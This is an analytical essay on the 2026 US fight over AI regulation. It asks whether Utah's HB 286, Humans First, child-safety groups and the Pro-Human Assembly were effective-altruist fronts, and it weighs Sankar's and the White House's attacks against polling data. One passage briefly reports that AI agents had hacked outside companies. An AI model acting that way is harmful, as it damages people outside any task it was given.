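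Encode's ties to effective altruism are more mixed. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic group. In 2024 it received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of that network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. These are progressive donors from outside the movement. The Dossier says that Encode also takes money from the Future of Life Institute and traces that money to Dustin Moskovitz, who was never the institute's main donor. Encode's campaigns tie it more closely to the movement. It has now run major ones with both the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project, which makes it a close associate of the movement's organisations, though not an effective altruist group itself.

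Fiefia had been trying to regulate technology companies for a year before the gift. His first major bill, in 2025, gave people the right to move their data from one social media service to another. He told KSL NewsRadio that he had written to Utah's two US senators about AI in June of that year. He traces his distrust to his time at Google, where he managed a team that helped other companies use an early AI model and concluded that "Big Tech cares about their bottom line". He also told Republican activists that it was especially important to defend states' rights when their party held the White House.

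However, none of this earlier work was about AI escaping human control. Fiefia may have cared about that too, but the parts of HB 286 that address it more likely came from the lobbyists or the California law. The Dossier was probably right that safety groups shaped the bill, but wrong to treat its sponsor as their recruit rather than, like Wiener, their ally. Fiefia does not call himself an effective altruist or argue from the movement's beliefs, and he shares no known staff with it. His only financial link to the movement is one gift from an associate of its organisations.

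### Why parents supported it

About a dozen child-safety organisations, led by Utah's Child First Policy Center, wrote to the state's legislative leaders in February. They argued that "nothing in the bill runs counter to the priorities of the Republican Party". The Center also spent a few thousand dollars on digital billboards in Salt Lake City telling Sacks to "Stay away from our AI transparency bills", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026).

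ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety, sent a letter from parents who had lost children to online harms. The parents compared AI companies with an industry they already knew, one that "moves fast and dismisses concern" because it expects nobody to hold it responsible. They called HB 286 "the bare minimum" and were angry that the White House had offered no specific objections, legal arguments or amendments.

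The Dossier's subtitle accuses activists of using children "to smuggle AI regulation into red states", and some evidence fits this. When introducing the bill to the committee, Fiefia talked about children first. In the best-known poll on the bill, 90% of Utah voters supported making developers "manage critical risks and protect children", but the combined wording makes it impossible to tell how many cared about the critical risks. The Child First Policy Center put a 90% figure on a billboard. Encode (in text messages), the Center and ParentsRISE! all complained about "unelected" officials in Washington, which suggests that they shared talking points, although this is an obvious complaint to make about a presidential adviser.

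People in AI safety also discuss the tactic openly. Transformer suggested that worries about jobs and surveillance "may be the gateway that gets x-risk [existential risk] on the table".

But the children's provisions were a real part of the bill, with their own plan, incident reports and fines. A parent could support the bill for those provisions alone. Some conservatives also defended the bill without giving either children or extinction as their main reason. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the paper that had exposed Encode's gift, called the bill "measured" and pointed out that it created no new agency.

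The bill's most famous witness, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, did have a tie to effective altruism. Scott Alexander had called him a long-time effective altruist during the SB 1047 fight, and The Dossier says he spoke at the movement's main conference in 2017. It also says the movement's network put him in the Salt Lake City hearing room, where he testified for the bill, but it gives no evidence that anyone sent him.

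### Humans First

Humans First holds small public meetings about AI around the country and calls itself nonpartisan. In March 2026 its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from the big AI companies and their investors. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting that month in a Manhattan church, attended by about 75 people, from Trump supporters to environmentalists. During the meeting, Sacks shared an article on X that attacked Humans First. The post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the article "troubling".

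The article, *Astroturf and EA Dollars* by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in The Dossier, applied the label directly, calling Humans First "a censorship vehicle, constructed by the Effective Altruist (EA) left". Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that Sacks repeated one of Schachtel's phrases when he dismissed the group as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language".

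Schachtel was largely right about where the group came from. He reported that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who both worked at the Center for AI Safety, had incorporated Humans First in California and added a lobbying arm two months later. He also reported that the Center had received over $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the group's organisers, confirmed to NBC that the Center had incubated Humans First. He said the Center had also lent the group money, which the group would repay once it had raised donations.

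The Center answered that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". This was surprising from an organisation that Open Philanthropy had largely funded, though by 2026 the Center had good reason to want some distance. Humans First therefore began with a tie to effective altruism through its founders and probably its money. Schachtel also complained that the Humans First website did not name the group's founders or funders. If that was true, the criticism was fair, since the group wants to expose the influence of big money.

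He had much less evidence for the charge of censorship. He quoted no proposal from Humans First to restrict what AI systems may say, and the campaign that NBC described was about political donations.

None of the four people who spoke for the group has a known history in effective altruism. Joe Allen, a senior fellow, had covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room*. Amy Kremer, who ran the group's work with conservatives, was a former Tea Party leader who had co-founded Women for Trump. On the left, Ornstein had organised for the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine, had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

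Allen took the article as an insult. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC, adding, correctly, that he had been working on the subject for many years. Schachtel partly concedes that conservatives' distrust of AI did not come from effective altruists. When he writes about Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed a declaration on AI with the Future of Life Institute, he says the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them."

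The group moved to the right over the following months. In May it published a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to have powerful AI systems vetted before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). By June Kremer was its chair, and she told The New York Times that the "monster of social media" had inspired her to get involved (*From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, 2026). In October, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) described the group as conservative-led, with a platform called "America First AI Policy".

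This did not end the suspicion. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), a columnist wondered whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had started. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) made a similar accusation but blamed the left. People close to the administration also disowned the group, and one told Axios that nobody in it had access to the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

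The group had critics on the left too. Spitfire News objected that one of the group's organisers had praised Marsha Blackburn's AI plan, and quoted McCoy as saying that he had made "weird bedfellows".

### Geoffrey Miller's reply

One member of Humans First, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, does call himself an effective altruist. In his reply to Sacks in March, he said he was also an AI safety advocate, a political conservative and a member of the group. He was angry about what he considered a misrepresentation, and he urged other effective altruists to fight back harder when federal officials smeared their movement.

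Miller calls himself an effective altruist, so people who said that Humans First included effective altruists were right. After a 48-minute interview for *War Room* in September 2025, he told other effective altruists that he had been trying out arguments about AI risk on Trump's supporters, and asked which ones had worked best. Opponents suspected effective altruists of doing this.

That looks less sinister because Miller isn't pretending to be a conservative. He says his years of posts on X make him an insider on the right, and he was open about being an effective altruist. Few people in the movement are conservatives, but Miller is both. Schachtel's article doesn't account for people like him, because it treats effective altruists as a left-wing group trying to get into conservative politics from outside.

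Having Miller, an effective altruist, as a member does not make the group a front for the movement. He is not known to have founded, funded or run it. Zhang and Agarwal matter far more to the question because they created the organisation.

### A front or an alliance?

A front is an organisation that looks independent but does what a hidden backer wants. Partners in an alliance have their own reasons for working together, even if one of them provides most of the funding. Both arrangements can involve grants, so a list of grants cannot distinguish them. Better evidence is who makes the decisions, whether the partners could leave without losing much, and whether they held their positions before they received funding.

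The campaign for HB 286 looks like an alliance on all three counts. The safety groups probably supplied much of the text, but Fiefia chose to sponsor the bill and kept defending it when his own party's White House told him to stop. He could have dropped it at any time, which would have pleased the president. One gift of $10,000 did not make him dependent on Encode. His quarrel with technology companies predated the gift, though his interest in catastrophic risk may not have. The child-safety groups were at least as free to leave, and the Child First Policy Center paid for its own billboards.

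Humans First is harder to judge, partly because it changed. The Center for AI Safety's staff set it up and the Center lent it money in its first months, so the staff presumably made the important decisions then. The group also presented itself as a movement of everyday people, so "astroturf" was a reasonable description of it at that stage, although the people who came to its meetings seem to have been genuine volunteers with sincere worries.

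By October a Trump supporter chaired the group, and its platform included visa restrictions. Many people in AI safety want export controls on advanced chips, but visa restrictions are an odd cause for effective altruists, who try to value people equally wherever they live. The simplest explanation is that conservatives were by then making at least some of the decisions. The platform alone does not prove that the group was independent, because a backer might accept it to make the group more convincing.

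Allen and Kremer could also break with the Center more easily than Humans First could, because both had followings before they joined, while the organisation owed the Center money. NBC's report doesn't give the size of the loan or describe the Center's power over the board, which would both help in judging how independent the group is. Allen's views certainly came before the money. There is less evidence about what Kremer thought of AI before she joined, though many conservative parents share her complaint about social media.

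On balance, Humans First began as a project of people with ties to effective altruism and had become closer to an alliance by the autumn. The label "effective altruist" was therefore partly accurate for the organisation, but inaccurate for most of the conservatives who joined it or signed its letters. They have no known ties to the movement, and few effective altruists would support their group's demand on visas.

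Some safety campaigners now court conservatives openly. In July 2026, Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The campaign is not a front, because the group announced it publicly, though critics can still call it an attempt to buy support.

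### Bereaved parents and Common Sense Media

Child-safety campaigners already supported AI laws. Parents Together backed SB 1047, and many more groups helped defeat the moratorium. Yet opponents of regulation do not seem to have called any bereaved parent or parents' group effective altruist. The Dossier labels parents by implication when it says that the network behind HB 286 "mobilized parents", which casts them as its instruments. Townhall's *The Left's Cult of 'Effective Altruism' Will Doom America's AI Future* adds Bernie Sanders to the supposed cult but names no child-safety group.

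Naming them would have been risky. A politician who accuses a grieving mother of working for a billionaire's philosophy will probably lose the argument, whatever the facts. Saying someone else has exploited her is safer, but it still suggests she cannot judge a bill for herself.

The closest connection between these groups and the movement is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles for keeping people in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which has ties to effective altruism, organised it, and Hardin (2026) announced it for the institute on 4 March. Three signatories campaign for children's safety: ParentsRISE!, the anti-cyberbullying group David's Legacy Foundation, and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation. Megan Garcia started the third after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot, killed himself. Other signatories include the teachers'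 union AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

The institute had more control over the declaration than it would have had over an ordinary joint letter. Participants told The Verge that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited them to the meeting in New Orleans where the coalition agreed on the text. But Randi Weingarten, who leads the AFT, helped draft it and said her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The parents' groups had also been working separately, campaigning against social media companies before they took up AI.

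None of the three groups is known to take money from the effective altruism movement or share staff with it, and signing the declaration does not tie them to it. Among the child-safety campaigners, only the Center for Humane Technology, which also signed, has a tie to the movement, through its grant from the Future of Life Institute.

Common Sense Media, which rates films, apps and games for parents, is probably the best-known child-safety organisation in the country. It played only a small part in the Utah fight. When Fiefia presented his other bill to the House, he cited its finding that 72% of teenagers had tried a companion chatbot. Common Sense Media dates from 2003, six years before Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. It has no known tie to effective altruism, and no prominent opponent of AI regulation is known to have claimed one.

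## September 2026: The Trump administration makes effective altruism its opponent

Before September 2026, most of those who blamed effective altruists for AI regulation were investors and writers, along with a few politicians such as Cruz and Sacks. That month, Defense Department officials attacked the movement by name, and a memo against it circulated in the White House. The officials were responding to a series of warnings about AI, many from people who build it.

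### The warnings and the "hoax"

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, resigned from Anthropic and went on a media tour. According to *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity this decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's safety by racing to build AI that can improve itself. Two safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also left Google DeepMind. Chughtai wrote that humanity might be running out of time, and Engels moved to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

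Some heads of AI companies were worried too. AI agents had recently hacked outside companies, and Curi and Caputo report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for slower development. Amodei had been issuing warnings for longer.

On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was "a hoax". Scribner reports that Trump also compared fears of AI to his impeachments and to "Russiagate", his name for the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. Trump does not mention effective altruism in the remarks that Scribner quotes.

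In September 2026, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X from the account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who is also Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 16 September, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised, laid over the Pentagon. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) quotes the caption as "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

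*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor article, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The article's summary describes them as people who focus on reducing harm from AI and does not mention their work on other causes, such as malaria nets. By then, even neutral journalists were describing the movement to readers as a side in the AI debate.

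Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also attacked the movement. Forlini quotes him accusing it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". These words probably come from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year over the limits the company set on military use of Claude. That dispute was with a supplier and had little to do with whether Congress should regulate AI.

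Michael's remark is a clear case of labelling by implication, because he attributed the whole push for AI safety to a single ideology. Taken literally, the remark would apply to Altman, although two directors with links to effective altruism helped dismiss him in 2023.

It might also cover some of Michael's colleagues. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails for AI. The administration was ridiculing the demand for rules while some of its staff worked on them. Forlini thinks the administration wanted to prevent regulation because it feared falling behind China and hurting a stock market that AI companies had lifted. She describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit public worry about AI "before it hardens into legislation".

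### "Shrimp over families"

The memo began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, report that a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it with the president in mind. They do not name the adviser. The memo shows what the adviser thought would persuade Trump, but it was not a statement of policy.

The adviser accuses effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and says they put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and, most recently, "possible machine minds over Americans". The accusations also include abortion and veganism.

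Most of these charges start from something true. Effective altruists do try to give a child in Malawi the same weight as a child in Ohio, but that does not put the foreigner first. Their money goes abroad mainly because it saves more lives there per dollar. Some of them fund work on shrimp because farms kill hundreds of billions of shrimp a year and hardly any other donors care. But someone can think that so many animals deserve some attention without thinking that a shrimp matters more than a child. "Shrimp over families" is a poor description of the movement's priorities, since most of the people it has saved through GiveWell were young children.

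The adviser names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot". Those connections are real, despite both Amodeis' disavowals. But Curi and Caputo note that the adviser does not directly tie Dario Amodei to abortion, veganism, animals or digital minds. The adviser also mentions Bankman-Fried without connecting him to these subjects.

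Much of the list sounds more like the views of Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, defends abortion and inspired many of the movement's founders. The adviser could have made a better case about machine minds, because Anthropic has run a research programme on the possible welfare of its AI models since 2025.

The choice of Amodei also had a lot to do with politics. Musk called for a slowdown too, and in 2022 he called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", which is closer to admitting shared beliefs than anything Amodei has said recently. Anthropic's staff have more ties to the movement than the staff of Musk's companies, so the adviser had some reason to pick Amodei. But Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies found him an easy target because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. One called him the embodiment of a "globalist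 approach to innovation". Months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting with the president. White House officials advised against it, and one explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

### Sankar's argument

The fullest case against the movement came from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press, calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". The argument has four steps:

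1. Effective altruists hold values that most Americans would find alien.
2. Their money built the institutions of AI safety.
3. Those institutions drive the demand for AI regulation.
4. The demand therefore serves effective altruists and not the public.

Sankar compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who thought their insight into the future entitled them to force everyone else to comply. He begins with Coxon's resignation, and so presents his argument as an explanation of that month's warnings.

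### Are the values alien, and does it matter?

Sankar writes that effective altruists see no reason why one country or one species should come first, or why we should value our own children above countless later generations. This fairly summarizes the views of the movement's more demanding philosophers. Most people put their family and country first, and they would not elect a politician who promised to do otherwise.

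These values matter a great deal in an argument about foreign aid, because money spent abroad can't be spent at home, but they matter less in one about human extinction, which would kill Americans along with everyone else. A law that reduced the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save, on average, 3,400 of the 340 million people in the United States. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they assess a regulation, so the law would be worth about $44 billion even to a government that cared only about Americans now alive.

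A longtermist would pay far more for the same law, because they would also count everyone who might live in the future. Sankar's objection is therefore a good one against anyone who uses longtermism to justify ruinously expensive rules, but it is weak against a bill like Utah's HB 286. That bill mostly required companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would probably have cost much less than $44 billion.

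The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows how much any of these laws would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is zero would put the benefit at zero. Sankar seems to be close to this view, since Bolt (2026), in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*, reports that he rejects the danger itself. His main disagreement with the people he criticises may therefore be about what AI can do, and comparing their values with those of other Americans won't settle that.

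People can also dislike the movement's values without sharing Sankar's politics. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-wing New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement to justify hoarding wealth. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) thinks the movement's excesses are much worse than the "doomerism" Trump complained about.

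### Did the movement's money build AI safety?

Sankar's claim is better supported here, since Coefficient Giving's grants did help to build the field. Rao (2026), a less hostile observer, also describes a powerful network in *EA Safety*. As a fellow blogger, he has been in contact for nearly 20 years with the movement's neighbours, the rationalists, who try to improve their own reasoning, and he has friends among them. He says that a scene that began as a single blog has become a set of powerful institutions shaping the future of AI, and that he can no longer safely ignore it. But Rao calls the whole landscape the "EA formation", which makes effective altruism sound larger than it is, since many rationalists have never joined the movement.

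Sankar writes of "overlapping institutions and fortunes", and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is probably his best example. Tallinn helped to found and finance the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In 2021 he also led the first large funding round for Anthropic, which builds advanced AI.

Strom (2026) overstates this point in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, arguing that nearly everyone in AI safety is connected to the movement and that its organisations are "for all intents and purposes, a clan". Strom is right that Bankman-Fried led a large funding round for Anthropic, which raised $580 million in 2022. But FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, so the investment is weak evidence of who influences the company now. Members of a clan would also tend to act together, but Coxon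 resigned from the company that Strom puts at the clan's centre, then publicly accused it of irresponsibility.

### Does the movement drive the demand for regulation?

Effective altruist organisations helped to write SB 1047 and HB 286, and people who worry about losing control of AI owe many of their arguments to research funded by the movement's donors. The movement therefore drives part of the demand for regulation. Sankar's argument requires it to drive most of that demand, and the earlier fights are evidence against this. Republican governors wanted to keep laws that their own states had passed, actors had already gone on strike over digital replicas, and bereaved parents took up AI after campaigning about social media.

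But those groups mostly worried about other harms, and Sankar was writing about warnings of catastrophe, where the movement has more influence. The Free Press presented his essay as a counterweight to pieces it had just published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Niall Ferguson and others. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier worked for a research group within the effective altruism movement, but Ferguson, a conservative historian, has no known tie to it. The title of Sankar's essay, which an editor may have chosen, attributes "the AI warnings" to one ideology without distinguishing between the two men.

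This infers membership from agreement. If someone's fear of AI is itself the evidence that effective altruists have influenced them, every person who becomes afraid adds to the evidence, and nothing could count against the theory. Strom avoids this mistake at one point by granting that some of the alarm is "certainly organic", though he thinks much of it is manipulation.

### Whom would regulation serve?

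Sankar thinks effective altruists' real aim is control, and that they agree only that "you should not be in control" of the future. This charge is more serious than the claim that regulation would serve the effective altruists who want it, which is trivially true because any law serves the aims of the people who campaign for it.

Sankar cites Bankman-Fried as proof that talk of protecting humanity can hide self-interest. Before his fraud came out, Bankman-Fried promised to give away a fortune to protect humanity from existential risk. Sankar is right that such talk can hide self-interest, and the example is a good reason to examine anyone who stands to profit from a rule. But it does not fit Coxon well, because he says he left Anthropic before his shares vested and so gave up money to speak.

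The movement's financial interests are also less clear than Sankar suggests. Torres expects Anthropic's public offering to bring billions of dollars to effective altruism. If that is right, many effective altruists will gain when AI companies do well, and a law that seriously slowed the industry would cost them money. For this reason, Williams (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Sankar's in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that other people should lead the opposition.

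Moderate regulation could fit both accounts, since it might help Anthropic by holding back smaller rivals, as in Andreessen's bootlegger argument. In a post that Strom reproduces, the group Innovation Council says that Amodei wants a "regulatory monopoly". That is a reasonable suspicion about particular bills, and someone could test it by checking which companies a bill covers. SB 1047 and HB 286 both applied only to developers of the largest models, so they were poorly suited to holding back small competitors. A ban on superintelligence would hurt Anthropic at least as much as anyone else.

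Lenin's vanguard is a poor comparison for most of the people in these fights. They took bills to elected legislatures, lost several times and accepted the result. Without new laws, decisions about advanced AI stay mainly with the executives of a few companies, not with the ordinary reader whom Sankar addresses as "you".

### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

Even if Sankar were right about all the money, it would not follow that AI is safe or that regulation is a mistake. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. For example, another post that Strom reproduces, from the British magazine *spiked*, called superintelligent AI "a myth pushed by the Silicon Valley cult of Effective Altruism". Whether engineers can build such a system depends on facts about computers, which would be the same if the movement had never existed. The idea is also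 older than the movement. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Most voters cannot test an AI model, so they have to rely on experts, and they can reasonably trust an expert less if a donor pays for one conclusion. This is a reason to look for evidence that does not come from the donor's grantees. Some existed in September, because AI agents had hacked outside companies, and that was true no matter who funded research on such incidents. Altman and Hassabis were also warning about their own products, though a cynic could reply that calling a product dangerously powerful is a way to advertise it.

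The same test would apply to Sankar, whose company sells AI to the government and could lose business if regulators slowed it down. His job does not make him wrong either. He has been less hostile to Anthropic in business than his essay might suggest. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir still works with the company. He can buy Anthropic's software and oppose its politics without contradiction, but the continued work suggests that he doesn't consider the movement's influence at Anthropic a reason to avoid the company.

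### Who pays for advocacy

The best defence of the campaign is that voters may fairly ask who pays the people trying to persuade them. Donors can change a debate without corrupting anyone or changing anyone's mind. If a donor funds ten sincere researchers because they fear AI, and none who don't, the public will hear much more from one side. Coefficient Giving and a few other donors have funded enough AI safety work to have this effect, and voters could not allow for it if nobody told them.

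Steve Bannon was among the Trump allies who signed Humans First's May letter on vetting AI models. The Washington Examiner reports that effective altruists' role in the group's origins made other Trump allies wonder whether it was astroturf. Readers of the letter could reasonably want to know that history, though they can't judge from it whether vetting is a good idea.

Voters may ask the same question about the other side. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. One post that disclosed payment mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, which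 is apparently related to the group whose post about Amodei is quoted in Strom's column. The quotation is not evidence that anyone paid Strom. Model Republic is not neutral, because its publisher, the Midas Project, campaigns against AI companies.

A consistent rule would require both sides to disclose their donors and would let readers decide how much that matters. Michael and the memo's author went further, treating effective altruist origins as a reason to reject the case for AI safety altogether.

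### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, the day after Trump's "hoax" remark, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Both wanted tougher controls on AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and told AI executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who wanted guardrails. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

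Sanders and Bannon made nearly the same complaint about the technology industry that Sankar made about effective altruists: a small, wealthy group wants to decide the future for everyone else. Either complaint could apply to Amodei.

The two speakers disagreed sharply about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying China chips and American technology, before turning to rules at home. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) also describes the two men's proposals as far apart.

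Each proposal addresses the administration's main practical argument, that the United States would fall behind China if it slowed down. Under a treaty, the two countries would slow down together, which would work only if each could check that the other was complying. A quarantine is meant to hold China back whether it agrees or not, so that the United States could be careful without falling behind. The two plans are hard to combine, because inspectors and engineers would have to share information to verify a treaty, and a complete quarantine would prevent that. The threat of a quarantine might still help persuade China to negotiate.

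The disagreement between Bannon and Sanders is only modest evidence that they are independent of each other. If one movement had told both men what to say, it would presumably have settled a question this important, but a clever organiser might leave the disagreement alone because it makes a coalition look broad. Their records are better evidence, because Bannon was hostile to China, and Sanders to billionaires, long before either talked about AI.

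### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute organised the assembly, as well as the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. The physicist Max Tegmark founded the institute with Tallinn and three others in 2014. In 2015 it started one of the first large grant programmes for AI safety research, using $10 million from Musk and a smaller sum from Open Philanthropy.

The institute's largest gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Descriptions of the institute as mostly funded by Musk, including Weiss-Blatt's in 2023, seem to omit this gift. Weiss-Blatt lists Buterin among effective altruism's donors. If that is right, most of the institute's money came from the movement, though not from Moskovitz, contrary to The Dossier's claim. A single large gift also gives the donor less power than yearly grants would,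 because the recipient does not have to keep asking for more.

The institute does not call itself effective altruist. Like longtermists, it concentrates on threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Forlini notes that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hoping to make AI safer from the inside. The institute instead asked those companies in 2023 to pause, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence. Its proposals conflict with much of what Anthropic plans to build.

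The institute has clear ties to effective altruism through Tallinn and its early funding, but it sets its own policy. An opponent could accurately say that an organisation with those ties hosted Sanders and Bannon. It would be wrong to call the assembly a front, because the institute did not hide its role.

Neither Bannon nor Sanders has a known tie of his own, although the institute may well have influenced what Sanders proposes. At the assembly, Sanders announced that he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would introduce a bill the following week to ban the development of superintelligence. The institute had campaigned for almost exactly that for nearly a year. But Sanders has much older reasons to distrust the people building superintelligence. He calls himself a democratic socialist and has said that billionaires should not exist, a view that also applies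 to the billionaires who fund effective altruism.

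## Autumn 2026: Public opinion, the midterm elections and the effect of the label

The Trump administration's September campaign put effective altruism back in the news seven weeks before the midterm elections. The people who used the label could have hoped it would draw attention to the movement, make voters doubt the warnings about AI, make candidates lose, or embarrass conservatives and unions into leaving their allies. The campaign clearly drew journalists' attention, but there is much less evidence that it changed minds or broke up alliances. The Democratic landslide in November makes any effect on votes hard to identify.

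### How many Americans have heard of effective altruism

Before the campaign, hardly anyone knew what effective altruism was. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, and estimated that 12% would pick the term from a list as something they had heard of. Many of them would be guessing, since 8% claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. The researchers also asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words. By a lenient standard, 1–2% of adults had really heard of it. Fewer than 1% met a strict standard, which required them to mention a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible, or a person linked to the movement, including through a scandal. *Pulse 2024*, which covers the previous year's survey, has almost the same figures.

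Some polls give much higher numbers. In 2023 YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* disputes that figure. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to know the term, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks. About 16% claimed to know it in a later survey, so the FTX scandal does not seem to have changed awareness much.

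There is no known comparable survey from after September 2026. Awareness has probably risen, given the amount of coverage. Gyauch-Lewis wrote in October that the movement had faded from view after FTX and was now "back in the news in a big way", and attributed its return to the Defense Department's post. Peter Singer noted that *The Economist* had put effective altruism on its cover as "this century's biggest idea" (Singer, 2026, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). But readers of such magazines tend to be educated and well paid, and such people were already the most likely to have heard of it. Even if awareness had tripled from 2% to 6%, the label would still have meant nothing to 94% of adults.

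The attention hurt effective altruists. Olvera complained that the movement had paid for bed nets and cheap housing but was now known for saying that AI will kill everyone. Olvera also complained that much of the movement was keeping quiet while the administration singled it out.

### What people think of the movement once they know it

Most people who know effective altruism like it. In 2025, 65–70% of the people who passed one of the two tests had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. These percentages are based on very few people, since 2% of 5,600 is only 112. In 2024, 51% of those who passed the strict test had a positive view and 38% a negative one. The difference between the two years could easily be due to chance.

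As more recent evidence, Singer cites an October article in *The Economist* and writes, without giving a figure, that most people familiar with effective altruism's tenets support the movement. He compares this with Trump's net approval rating of minus 26 points. The comparison is not fair, because nearly every American has an opinion of Trump, while the few who know effective altruism are an unusual group.

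People's first reactions to the movement are a better guide to general public opinion. Rethink Priorities gave people who did not know the movement a short description that mentioned cost-effective charities, global poverty, factory farming and the risks of AI. 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. Among Republicans, 50% reacted positively, compared with 67% of Democrats. Republicans' opinion had fallen more than most since 2024, but only 10% of them reacted negatively.

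The description was friendly, and a hostile one would have produced worse results. But the name alone makes a weak insult, since "effective" and "altruist" are both compliments. A speaker who wants it to hurt has to add an unflattering explanation, as the White House memo did with "shrimp over families". Mentioning FTX might also work. People who had heard of the company rated effective altruism about a point lower than people who had not, although the two groups probably differed in other ways.

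### What Americans thought about AI in late September

The best poll on AI from that autumn is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

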